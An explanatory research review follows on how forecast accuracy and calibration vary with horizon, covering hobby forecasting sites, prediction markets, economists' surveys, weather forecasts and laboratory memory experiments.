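Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project, reported to IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. It had far more forecasts, but most looked only one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy published a graph from one of the project's internal reports that plots accuracy, measured by AUROC, against the number of days before a question closed. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance, while "superforecasters", the project's best performers, were well above chance and about as accurate as they were 125 days out. Both groups were almost always right just before the close. AUROC measures only discrimination, so the graph does not show whether either group was calibrated.

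Part of the improvement near the close may occur because less time remains for the event to happen. Suppose an earthquake has a 1% chance of striking a region each week, and forecasters must estimate the probability that one will strike within a year. The correct forecast at the start is 41%. If 48 weeks pass without an earthquake, it falls to 4%. The expected Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.04, although the forecasters know no more about earthquakes than they did at the start.

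### Hobby forecasters on PredictionBook and Metaculus

PredictionBook and Metaculus are websites where volunteers forecast public events. PredictionBook also includes forecasts of private events. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by 1,846 people. It grouped the forecasts by the time between the forecast and its resolution, when the question was answered.

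Its overconfidence index is how far all the forecasts would have to move toward 50% to get the best possible Brier score, as a percentage of each forecast's distance from 50%. With an index of 10%, for example, a forecast of 80% should move to 77% and one of 20% to 23%. A negative index means the forecasts should move away from 50%.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Brier score expected if calibrated | Overconfidence index |
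|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 10.4% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 10.4% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 9.3% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 8.2% |

As the horizon grew, the calibration curves got worse, even though the forecasts appeared to become more accurate and less overconfident. At longer horizons, events happened less often than people had predicted, at almost every level of probability.

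Both results can be true because the index gives opposite signs to errors towards 50% and errors away from it. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 events a 20% chance and 20 events an 80% chance. Eight of the first group happen (10%) and eight of the second (40%), so she expects 32 events and gets 16. Her high forecasts are far too confident and should move towards 50%, but her low forecasts aren't confident enough and should move away from it. The two corrections cancel, so her overconfidence index is zero, while her expected calibration error is 0.16.

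This is roughly what happened on PredictionBook. Most long-range forecasts were below 50%, and events happened even less often than predicted, so these forecasts looked too cautious and offset the ones that had wrongly said "probably". The index also depends on how far forecasts are from 50%, because it compares the excess of the actual Brier score over the expected one with the forecasts' average squared distance from 50%. That excess barely changed, from 0.024 for forecasts under one year to 0.022 for those over five years, but the long-range forecasts were further from 50%.

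Rethink Priorities also fitted a straight-line correction for each horizon, using half of the forecasts from people who had made at least 25 forecasts. Here p is the stated probability.

| Horizon | Fitted correction | 30% becomes | 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.940p − 0.015 | 27% | 74% |
| 1–3 years | 0.912p − 0.107 | 17% | 62% |
| 3–5 years | 0.893p − 0.084 | 18% | 63% |
| Over 5 years | 0.859p − 0.109 | 15% | 58% |

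On this estimate, an 80% forecast for an event more than five years away should have been 58%, and a 100% forecast should have been 75%. But the lines can't be right for low forecasts, because they turn a five-year forecast of 10% into a negative number. When the analyst applied them to the other half of the data, only the forecasts of under a year came out well calibrated. The analyst presents the lines as a rough indication of the direction of the errors and advises against using them to correct real forecasts.

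The Metaculus data covered 798 questions and included only the crowd's combined forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent answers. The crowd was underconfident overall, and its forecasts with horizons under a year were very well calibrated. At longer horizons, events again happened less often than the crowd predicted, though few of those forecasts gave high probabilities.

One possible explanation is that forecasters neglected the base rate. Most of the questions ask whether a particular event will happen, and people tend to write them about events that sound plausible. By late 2019, only 29% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions had ended in "yes". Someone with no special knowledge who started at 50% would have been far too high on average.

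The PredictionBook data also provide a little evidence about learning. The overconfidence index was 47.8% among people who made a single forecast and 5.6% among those who made more than 100. Practice could explain the difference, but so could poor forecasters leaving early. Among the people with more than 100 forecasts, the index was 7.0% for their first 50 and 7.9% for their last 50. They may have moved on to harder questions, since other users' overconfidence on the same two sets rose from 9.5% to 13.4%. Late feedback may also explain the lack of progress, because many of the first 50 questions had no answer yet when these people made their last 50 forecasts.

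### Easier questions at longer horizons

The better Brier scores at long range are probably an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of several groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Suppose Metaculus opens a question on whether a stable country will split up within five years. The crowd gives it a 10% chance at the start and 5% a year before the deadline. Another question, on whether the challenger will win a close election, opens a year before the vote. The crowd gives the challenger a 60% chance at the start and 40% a month before the vote. Neither event happens.

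| Time before the answer | Country splits up | Challenger wins | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1 year | 0.0025 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 1 month | – | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The later forecast is better on each question, but the five-year forecasts have by far the best average because the only question open five years ahead was an easy one.

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous author niplav, compares forecasting horizon with accuracy in three ways, using nearly 50,000 data points from Metaculus and about 44,000 from PredictionBook. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was close to zero, at 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. When niplav averaged the forecasts on each question, questions with a longer range had slightly better (lower) scores, with correlations of −0.01 and −0.05. The expected pattern appeared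 only in comparisons of forecasts on the same question, where later forecasts were generally more accurate than earlier ones on both sites.

The comparison within questions is the most informative of the three because it holds the subject fixed. It still includes the automatic improvement described in the earthquake example, and the result concerns accuracy, not calibration. The data also did not establish how far ahead people can forecast. Estimates by niplav of the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance ranged from less than a day to 10²¹ years, depending on the curve, the website and the type of comparison.

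### When the outcome determines the horizon

The choice of questions can't easily explain why events happened less often than predicted at long range, since a well-calibrated forecaster should give lower probabilities to less likely events. But how analysts measure the horizon might explain some of the gap.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 events, all on the same day, a 50% chance each of happening within six years. Fifty of them happen, spread evenly over the period, and each of those questions resolves on the day of its event. The other fifty resolve "no" at the end of the six years. If an analyst sorts the forecasts by time to resolution, about 42 resolved in under five years, and all of those came true. Of the 58 that took longer, only eight came true, or 14%. The forecasts look much too cautious at short range and much too confident at long range, even though they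 were perfectly calibrated.

Rethink Priorities and niplav both measured the horizon as the time to resolution, so this effect could have lowered the share of long-range forecasts that came true. Its size is unknown. It does not affect questions with a fixed date, such as elections. The PredictionBook data do not show the corresponding excess of events at short range, but the many questions with short deadlines could have hidden it. Sorting forecasts by the time to the original deadline would remove the problem.

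People overestimate the chance that an event will happen by a deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, compared two kinds of Metaculus questions. They used only questions due to be answered by August 2024, because a sample with later deadlines would include events that had happened early but miss those still pending. For 775 questions, the answer came on a scheduled date, as with an election. The other 798 were about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as "Will Ukraine sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024?" The 202 active forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated on questions with scheduled dates. When they gave a 25% chance, the event happened 23.2% of the time on those questions, but only 17.1% of the time when it could happen at any time.

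The two economists attribute the difference to impatience. Metaculus awards points soon after the answer is clear, so a forecaster who predicts an event can collect early if it happens but must wait for the deadline if it doesn't. Someone who prefers early rewards gains by overstating the chance. In their simplest model, a forecaster who believes the probability is P should report

(P + er) / (1 + er),

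where e is the probability that the event happens early and r is the extra value of an early reward. With P at 40%, e at 20% and r at 10%, the best report is 41.2%.

That is a small distortion, and the observed one is much larger. For someone who believes the probability is 17.1% to report 25%, an early reward would have to be worth about 62% more than a late one, even if the event could only happen early. Points on a website might lose their appeal that fast, but forecasters may also expect the world to change faster than it does. Hoga and Lehmann found that the difference remained after they balanced the topics and compared each person's forecasts of the two kinds. The subject matter and the choice of forecasters are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but it could still come from impatience or from a general tendency to expect events too soon.

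### Prediction markets and time to expiry

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People often read the price as a probability, so 70 cents means 70%. Every trade has a time stamp, so it's easy to track how calibration changes as a contract nears its end.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, studied more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets that had each lasted over a month. Prices were fairly well calibrated near the end of a market. Earlier, they were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones, a pattern that economists call the favourite–longshot bias. Long-range prices were therefore underconfident, because they were too close to 50%.

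Their explanation is that a contract ties up money without paying interest. Suppose traders value a dollar paid at the end of the contract at 1/1.1 of a dollar today. At a price of 90 cents, buying is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the event is at least 99% likely. Betting against it costs 10 cents and is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the event is less than 89% likely. This deters more potential buyers than sellers, so the price falls below the probability traders assign to the event. For an event priced at 10 cents, the reverse happens and the price is too high. A long-dated price can therefore be a miscalibrated forecast even when the traders are well calibrated, and only traders who don't mind waiting for their money can profit from the error.

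The growth of Kalshi and Polymarket, two large exchanges, has since made far bigger samples available. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts up to the end of 2025. It converts each price to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and estimates the slope, the number by which the log odds must be multiplied to match the outcomes. If events happened about as often overall as predicted, a slope above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they were too extreme. A 70-cent contract has about an 81% chance of paying out if the slope is 1.74, and a 64% chance if it is 0.69.

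| Kalshi contracts | Last hour | 1–2 days out | 2–7 days out | Over a month out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month out, which agrees with Page and Clemen. The slope also varied by subject. Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon, on both Polymarket and Kalshi. Tied-up money can't explain this at short horizons, since a day's interest is trivial. The individual slopes are also less certain than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of trades may depend on one election. After allowing for this, Le estimates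 roughly half the variation among the slopes is noise.

Market prices can become less well calibrated in one respect as the outcome approaches. In *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) followed 2,189 markets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities over the final 48 hours before the day's peak. Two days out, the cheapest contracts were too expensive by about one percentage point. Six hours out, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents were too expensive by about ten points. Yet the Brier score for the whole range of temperatures improved steadily and was best in the last hour, so traders were getting better at picking the right temperature even though they trusted their favourites too much.

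In sports, the late error is in the opposite direction. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games in the spring of 2026. Between four hours and half an hour before the end of a game, prices were close to perfectly calibrated. In the last ten minutes they were much too close to 50%, with slopes of 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball and 4.56 for hockey. Hockey teams priced at 10 to 40 cents in those minutes almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions pay too much to exit them, but notes that inexperienced traders may also arrive late or informed ones may leave.

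The way time is measured may be partly responsible here too. The ten minutes are counted back from the actual end of the game, which nobody knows in advance. If a losing hockey team scores late and forces overtime, the trades made just before that goal no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The group therefore leaves out many of the games in which the weaker side came back. A trader who paid 40 cents may have judged the odds correctly from what she could see at the time.

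## Repeated forecasts by economists and meteorologists

Economists and meteorologists repeatedly forecast the same quantities at several horizons and regularly see the results. An economist may forecast one year's inflation eight times, starting almost two years before the year ends. All eight forecasts are about the same number, so the long-range questions can't be about easier subjects than the short-range ones, as they probably were on Metaculus and PredictionBook. The economist also gets one result a year at every horizon, so long-range results are almost as numerous over a career, though they take longer to arrive. If the long-range forecasts are worse calibrated, a shortage of results is unlikely to be the main reason.

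### The US Survey of Professional Forecasters

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a panel of professional forecasters how likely growth and inflation are to fall within each of several ranges. In May 2024, for example, they gave an average probability of 40% that core inflation that year would be between 2.5% and 2.9%. The spread of a forecaster's probabilities shows how uncertain they think they are.

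Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, analysed the answers from 1982 to 2022. The panel had about 30 to 50 members for most of the period after 1992. Measuring the forecasters' uncertainty takes some judgement, because they round their answers and often give most of the ranges zero probability. The most popular method fits a curve to each person's answers and takes the zeros literally. Bassetti and his colleagues instead treated each person's answers as rounded versions of an underlying distribution, which they estimated using the whole panel's answers.

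*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post by Del Negro on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, divides each forecast's squared error by the variance the forecaster had stated. This ratio should average one if stated uncertainty is right. The post reports average ratios of between two and four at horizons of one to two years, for both growth and inflation. At horizons of under a year, the averages were below one.

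If errors follow a normal distribution, an "80%" range extends 1.28 stated standard deviations on either side of the central forecast. When the real variance is twice the stated one, that range extends only 0.91 real standard deviations each way and covers 64% of outcomes.

| Squared error divided by stated variance | Outcomes inside a stated 80% range |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
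| 4 | 48% |

The estimates are very uncertain, particularly at long horizons. For growth, the ratio was clearly above one only at seven and eight quarters. For inflation, the 90% intervals included one at every horizon, so the data are compatible with well-calibrated forecasts. The general pattern held when the researchers left out the Covid period, but the degree of long-range overconfidence varied with the sample and depended heavily on how they converted the answers into variances.

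Disagreement about uncertainty can also raise the average ratio. For next year's growth, some forecasters stated a standard deviation below one percentage point and others stated one above two. Suppose half the panel states 1 and half states 2, and everyone's typical error is 1.5. The average stated figure equals the typical error, but the ratios are 2.25 and 0.56, which average 1.4. Some of the long-range overconfidence may therefore come from a very confident minority. The short-range ratio fell below one despite this effect, which makes that result more striking.

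### Telling uncertain times from calm ones

Widening every range by the same factor could correct overconfidence on average, but it would not help forecasters recognise which years will be hard to predict. Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024) tests that ability by relating the log of each error's size to the log of the stated standard deviation. A slope of one means that errors are 50% larger when forecasters state 50% more uncertainty. A slope of zero means that the size of their errors is unrelated to the uncertainty they state.

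For growth, the slope was close to zero at horizons beyond five quarters and statistically indistinguishable from one at three quarters or less. For inflation, the slope was between 0.2 and 0.5 at the longer horizons, so 50% more stated uncertainty went with errors only 8% to 22% larger. It rose towards one as the horizon shortened. Del Negro concludes that forecasters have a good idea of how uncertain the present is but can't predict whether the economy will become more or less predictable.

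The long-range half of this result is better supported. Michael Clements compared each forecaster's average stated uncertainty with the size of that person's errors and found little sign that more confident forecasters were more accurate at any horizon. For inflation at the longer horizons, they may have been less accurate.

### Ranges that change too little with the horizon

Clements used the same US survey, and his results for the average forecaster agree with the later ones. *Forecast Uncertainty – Ex Ante and Ex Post* (Clements, 2014) found overconfidence at horizons of a year or more and underconfidence at shorter ones. An earlier version, *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty* (Clements, 2012), covers the annual figures for 1983 to 2010 and suggests why forecasters are underconfident at short horizons.

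Annual growth compares average output in one year with average output in the year before. A rise in the first quarter lifts output for the whole year, while a rise in the last quarter lifts it for only three months. Growth for the year is therefore approximately

(q₁ + 2q₂ + 3q₃ + 4q₄ + 3q₅ + 2q₆ + q₇) / 4,

where the q's are the growth rates of seven consecutive quarters and q₄ belongs to the first quarter of the year in question. If quarterly growth rates are independent and equally variable, the uncertainty that remains at each survey follows from the weights of the quarters still to come.

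| Quarters ahead | Survey | Uncertainty remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | First quarter, year before | 100% |
| 6 | Third quarter, year before | 99% |
| 5 | Fourth quarter, year before | 94% |
| 4 | First quarter, same year | 83% |
| 3 | Second quarter, same year | 56% |
| 2 | Third quarter, same year | 34% |
| 1 | Fourth quarter, same year | 15% |

The panel's errors shrank about as much as this simple model implies. Errors one quarter ahead were 18% as large as those two years ahead for growth, and 25% as large for inflation. The forecasters' stated uncertainty fell much less. In the fourth quarter, a range of half a percentage point on either side of the panel's average forecast would have contained about 95% of growth outcomes, but the forecasters' answers implied a full point on either side. Their "50%" ranges for inflation, centred on their own best guesses, contained the outcome 90%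 of the time.

Clements suggests that forecasters may not realise how much of the annual figure is already settled. If so, they could be overconfident at two years and underconfident at one quarter because the width of their stated ranges changes too little with the horizon. The forecasters of nuclear and border risks made a similar error when they raised their estimates too little as the window grew from 5 years to 25.

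Evidence from Europe conflicts with the short-range half of this pattern. Huang, Pilbeam and Pouliot (2022), in *Are macroeconomic forecasters optimists or pessimists?*, examined forecasts of euro-area growth, inflation and unemployment from the European Central Bank's survey between 1999 and 2020. Forecasters' stated uncertainty was lower than actual uncertainty at all eight horizons, including one quarter ahead. The units of the paper's figures are unclear, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. Kenny, Kostka and Masera had already found overconfidence in the same survey's forecasts of growth and inflation one and two years ahead, so the European result is more convincing at long range than at short range.

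### Overreaction in long-range forecasts

Forecasters can also be overconfident by moving their central forecast too far from its usual level. For example, economists who know little about growth eight years ahead should keep their forecasts of it close to the long-run average.

Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, tested this with average forecasts for 89 countries, some going back to 1989. The forecasts covered growth, inflation, consumption and investment, at horizons from the current year to an average for six to ten years ahead. They checked whether forecasts were too high after upward revisions, and whether unusually high forecasts turned out too high. They put all the figures in standard deviations so that volatile countries would not dominate.

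| Horizon | Effect of a revision on the later error | Effect of an already high forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Current year | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| 1 year | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| 2 years | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| 5 years | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| 6–10 years | −0.21 | −0.44 |

A negative number means overreaction. When forecasters raised their six-to-ten-year forecast by one standard deviation, the new forecast was on average 0.21 standard deviations too high. They revised their current-year forecasts too little.

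The pattern held in rich and emerging economies and for each of the four variables. It also held in a harder test, in which Halperin and Mazlish corrected each forecast using only the errors that earlier forecasts had revealed. The correction reduced total squared error by 2% for current-year forecasts, 11% for those one year ahead, 16% to 18% for two to five years ahead and 22% for six to ten years ahead. Long-range forecasters could therefore have done better by learning from the panel's record. However, the results of the longest forecasts take up to ten years to arrive, so this survey can't separate the effect of a long horizon from the effect of late feedback.

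The data include only average forecasts, so the short-range result is ambiguous. If each forecaster has a different piece of news and reacts to it rationally, the average forecast moves less than all the news together would justify. Under-revision of the average therefore does not show that any individual made a mistake. Over-revision is harder to explain this way, because scattered information makes the average move too little.

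Random noise could produce apparent overreaction, since a forecast that changes for no reason tends to be wrong by the amount it changed. But the noise would have to increase with the horizon to explain the whole pattern. Halperin and Mazlish argue against this explanation because forecasters in these data disagree no more about the distant future than about the near future. This does not rule out noise that the forecasters share.

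They favour the explanation that forecasters change their view of the long-run average too readily. Suppose an economy normally grows by 2% a year, and after one year of 4% growth forecasters conclude that its normal rate is 2.5%. Their forecast for next year may still be reasonable, because good years often follow good years. But their forecast for eight years ahead depends almost entirely on their estimate of the normal rate, so it will be about half a percentage point too high.

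### Why distant forecasts may look overconfident

Del Negro points to differences in forecasters' models and starting beliefs. Patton and Timmermann found in 2010 that forecasters disagree more as the horizon lengthens towards two years, which suggests that these differences matter more when there is less relevant news. A forecaster who trusts one model may report the uncertainty within that model but leave out the chance that the model is wrong. If each model implies a variance of 1, and the models' central forecasts differ with a variance of 1, a typical forecaster's errors will have a variance of 2. This would produce the ratio of two seen in the US survey. The explanation is less convincing at longer horizons, because disagreement in Halperin and Mazlish's data usually shrinks at horizons beyond one year.

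Forecasters may also underestimate the chance that the economy will change. Suppose a calm economy has a 3% chance each quarter of entering a lasting turbulent period, in which forecast errors have ten times their usual variance. The chance of turbulence is 3% after one quarter and 22% after eight, so someone who assumes that the calm will continue understates the variance by a factor of 1.3 at one quarter and 2.9 at eight. This fits the finding that forecasters know how uncertain the present is but not how uncertain the future will be.

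Bad luck is a third possibility. Forty years of surveys contain only about 40 annual outcomes, however many people forecast each one, and a single crisis can affect two successive two-year forecasts. If the ratio is 21 in one year out of ten and 1 in the other nine, it averages 3, and the "80%" ranges cover 74% of outcomes. They would cover 54% if the ratio were 3 every year. If crises that severe come only once a century, the forecasters were well calibrated and the sample happened to include more crises than expected.

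When Clements left out the financial crisis, errors in long-range growth forecasts became much smaller, but forecasters still overstated their uncertainty at short range. The choice of period also matters for inflation forecasts. Clements reports that Giordani and Söderlind found that ranges for inflation about a year ahead were too narrow between 1969 and 2001. At the same horizon, he found that stated uncertainty was about twice as large as it should have been between 1983 and 2010. The two studies used different methods, but the earlier period also included the volatile inflation of the 1970s.

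Rare shocks are therefore a serious objection to any precise estimate of long-range overconfidence. They are a weaker explanation for why stated uncertainty fails to track errors, because that test uses logarithms, which reduce the influence of the largest errors. They also do not easily explain why a correction based on past errors improved later forecasts in the 89-country data.

### How weather forecasts lose skill

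Weather forecasters get far more results than economists do. A service that forecasts rain in 42 cities receives 42 results a day at every lead time (forecast horizon). The results are not independent, because nearby cities share the same storms, but the service collects thousands of them within a year or two. The base rate is also much more stable than in economics.

Modern weather forecasts come from ensembles. A weather centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and if 30 of 50 runs produce rain, the raw forecast is a 60% chance of rain. The runs drift apart because small differences in the atmosphere grow. Eventually they vary as much as the weather on the same date in past years, and the forecast becomes the base rate, which meteorologists call climatology.

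A single run of a weather model does not revert to the base rate in this way. Once it has lost all connection with the real weather, it is no more accurate than using the weather from a day picked at random from past years. Its mean squared error is then twice the natural variance of the weather, which is double the error of forecasting the long-run average.

Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, measured how long 32-day ensemble forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts outperformed climatology. The advantage lasted 16 to 23 days for conditions at a particular place and moment, and considerably longer for averages over larger areas or longer periods. Research from the 1960s to the 1980s had put the limit at about two weeks.

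Before scoring the forecasts, Buizza and Leutbecher subtracted the model's average past error for each place, season and lead time. This correction keeps forecasts unbiased on average as they lose skill, because a model that is too warm by one degree on day 2 and three degrees on day 20 gets a different adjustment for each. Forecasters can estimate the errors without waiting for new weather by running the current model from past starting conditions and comparing the results with what happened. Buizza and Leutbecher used 20 years of such "reforecasts".

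### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, recorded 169,163 of the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. The forecasts ranged from the same day to nine days ahead. Their skill score is the percentage by which the forecasts improve on the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate of precipitation, about 21%.

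They also report the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Its square is the skill the forecasts would have had after the best possible straight-line correction, so the difference between the two figures is skill lost to miscalibration. (Any miscalibration that a straight line cannot remove would add to it.)

| Days ahead | Actual skill | Skill after correction | Lost to miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
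| 0 | 35.9% | 37.8% | 1.9 points |
| 1 | 32.4% | 33.1% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 16.1% | 17.3% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8.1% | 8.4% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 5.4% | 5.9% | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 2.7 |
| 8 | −12.0% | 3.1% | 15.1 |
| 9 | −8.2% | 2.5% | 10.7 |

Skill fell by more than 30 points as the lead time increased to six days, but miscalibration accounted for almost none of the fall. By this measure, forecasts made five days ahead were better calibrated than same-day forecasts. Same-day forecasts of a 20% chance of rain were particularly poor, because it rained after only 5.5% of them. Bickel and Kim suspect the cause was the software that the company's meteorologists used to edit forecasts, which seems to have treated all low probabilities as nearly the same.

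Beyond six days, the meteorologists rarely edited the computer's output, and calibration became much worse. The most common forecasts at eight and nine days were 0% and 60%, and 50% was very rare. At nine days, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time whatever the forecast, so well-calibrated forecasts would have had to stay within that range. Bickel and Kim stress that longer lead times don't make poor calibration inevitable.

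Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) confirmed this with a much larger sample in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, using 12.8 million rain forecasts collected from three providers between November 2008 and October 2010. Discrimination fell steadily with lead time, while calibration hardly changed until about seven days, when the forecasts suddenly became much worse. In the cooler half of the year, the skill score of CustomWeather, a commercial provider, fell from 15% at six days to −10% at seven and −27% at 14.

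The government's National Weather Service was a partial exception, though the study followed its forecasts only up to three days ahead. In the cooler months, its average forecast was too low by 1.7 percentage points one day ahead and 5.0 points three days ahead. Some of this error may have arisen because the researchers counted missing probabilities as zero, and the service did not usually display chances of 10%.

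The Weather Channel's long-range forecasts were still poorly calibrated. Bickel and colleagues found that in four Midwestern states, rain followed "60%" forecasts 52% of the time at six days but only 31% of the time at nine. At nine days, it also followed "0%" forecasts 21% of the time. Nationally, the eight-day and nine-day forecasts were again less accurate than always forecasting the base rate. The Weather Channel had been able to check its forecasts against results every day for years, and a table of how often it had rained after each forecast probability would have been enough to correct most of the error.

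## Laboratory experiments that delay the outcome or the feedback

Laboratory researchers can lengthen one delay while keeping the rest of the task the same, which is not possible with most records of real forecasts. They have delayed outcomes, feedback about results, and the effects of people's actions in a system they are trying to control. However, few were studying calibration, and many never asked participants how confident they were.

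### Confidence before an exam

Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec (1993) reported that people are more confident about a task when it is weeks away than when they are about to do it. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, found the same pattern with a real exam. Each of their 227 psychology students gave one set of ratings, either 28 days before the exam, a few minutes before it or just after learning their grades. On an 11-point scale, students asked 28 days ahead rated their likelihood of success at 8.2, and students about to sit the exam rated it at 7.0. There were only about 15 students for each combination of timing and instructions, and the difference was barely statistically significant. But *Mental Simulations, Affect, and Subjective Confidence* reports a similar fall in confidence between the first day of class and a midterm exam three and a half weeks later.

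Sanna and Schwarz did not compare these ratings with grades, but a predictable fall in confidence is a sign of bias. If students' average forecast always drops by ten points in the month before an exam, they must be too confident a month ahead, not confident enough just before the exam, or both.

In an experiment that Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez published in 1996, students predicted a month before an exam that they would score higher than they did. Their predictions were more realistic just after the exam, but as the professor handed back the papers, they predicted scores well below the ones they had earned. Their forecasts therefore became less accurate on average in the last few minutes before they learned their scores.

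Sanna and Schwarz removed the fall in confidence before an exam by changing what students thought about. Some students first listed three reasons they might do well, which was easy. Just before the exam, they rated their chances at 8.2, as high as other students had a month earlier. Students who listed three reasons they might do badly rated their chances at only 6.9, even with a month to go. Asking for 12 reasons had the opposite effect, because students who struggled to think of 12 ways to fail apparently concluded that failure was unlikely.

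The students were also too optimistic about their studying. The researchers combined students' answers about when they would finish studying and how much time they would spend on it into one figure in days. This forecast averaged 4.4 days among students a month away from the exam, while students at the exam-room door reported an actual figure of 0.3 days. Listing three reasons for failure cut the forecast to 1.1 days.

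Nerves may account for some of the late fall in confidence. Savitsky, Medvec and colleagues (1998), in *What, Me Worry?*, told some participants that "subliminal noise" might be making them feel keyed up. These participants were more confident about the coming task than those who weren't given this explanation for their feelings. Low confidence just before a test may therefore reflect physical arousal more than a better estimate of the odds.

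### Predicting one's own forgetting

A student's real chance of passing an exam can change during the month before it, which makes the exam studies hard to interpret. Studies of memory for word pairs are easier to interpret, because everyone's chance of success drops with time and the experimenter can measure the drop.

In *Predicting One's Own Forgetting* (Koriat, Bjork and colleagues, 2004), 60 students at the University of Haifa saw 60 pairs of words for four seconds each. After each pair, they stated the chance, from 0% to 100%, that they would recall the second word when they saw the first. Twenty students expected the test immediately, twenty the next day and twenty a week later. For the two later groups, every on-screen question restated the delay as "tomorrow" or "in a week".

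| | Immediate test | Next day | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 52% | 50% | 54% |
| Actual recall | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Recall of words given more than 50% | 76% | 50% | 32% |
| Discrimination (gamma) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Actual recall fell by two thirds over the week, but predictions did not fall. In every group, predictions averaged 81% for the words that students gave themselves more than a 50% chance of recalling. That average was nearly right for an immediate test but 49 points too high for a test a week later.

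Discrimination, measured by gamma, hardly changed. Gamma is calculated from pairs of words, one that a student recalled and one that the same student forgot. A pair is in the right order if the recalled word had the higher prediction. Ignoring ties, gamma is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a gamma of 0.70 means that 85% were in the right order. Students knew that they would remember related words better than unrelated ones, and they still remembered the related words better a week later.

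The loss was almost entirely in calibration, the opposite of The Weather Channel's pattern up to six days ahead. An average bias of 36 points means the miscalibration term of the Brier score was at least 0.36², or about 0.13. Someone who knew nothing about the individual words but gave each one the correct overall rate of 18% would have had a total Brier score of 0.15.

When the students estimated how many of the 60 pairs they would recall altogether, their answers were lower but varied just as little with the delay, at 37%, 41% and 43% for the three delays. They were underconfident by 16 percentage points about an immediate test and overconfident by 25 percentage points about a test a week later.

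The longer horizon was enough to make calibration much worse, because students did not apply what they already knew about forgetting from a lifetime of experience. The students made all these predictions before any test, so late feedback can't explain the errors.

### Asking about several delays at once

Koriat and colleagues showed that students did know that recall declines with time. They described the experiment to 22 other students and asked each one to estimate average recall after ten minutes, a day and a week. The average estimates fell steeply with time and did not differ significantly from actual recall. But when the researchers asked each participant about only one delay, the estimates were flat again, even though the question was still about other people.

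Further experiments narrowed down the cause. Each row of the table below comes from a different group of participants, and the last row shows estimates of forgetting converted to estimates of recall.

| Question | Immediate or 10 minutes | Day | Week | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own recall, delay varies from word to word | 67% | 57% | 49% | – |
| Others' recall, one delay | 35% | – | 40% | 37% |
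| Others' recall, one delay, after hearing about all three | 38% | – | 39% | 22% |
| Others' forgetting, one delay | 47% | – | 33% | 19% |

People who considered only one delay expected others to recall as much after a year as after no delay. Neither offering a small cash prize for accuracy nor asking people to imagine taking the test a week later made much difference. Asking how many words people would forget, rather than remember, made predictions depend on the delay again.

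The researchers propose that people think of forgetting as a change. When people are asked only about recall in a week, they have no other delay to compare it with, so they judge by how easy the words seem now. They think of the decline when the question includes two or more delays or the word "forget". Some participants may also have guessed that an experimenter who asks for three numbers wants three different ones. That would explain why the estimates fell, but not why they came so close to the real figures.

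Seeing several delays helped people predict their own memory, but they still adjusted too little for the delay. In the first row of the table, predictions fell by 18 points between ten minutes and a week, about half the drop in actual recall in the original experiment. The forecasters of nuclear and border risks also adjusted too little, even though they had answered for 5, 10 and 25 years together. If the memory result applies to world politics, people who considered only the 25-year question might have done worse.

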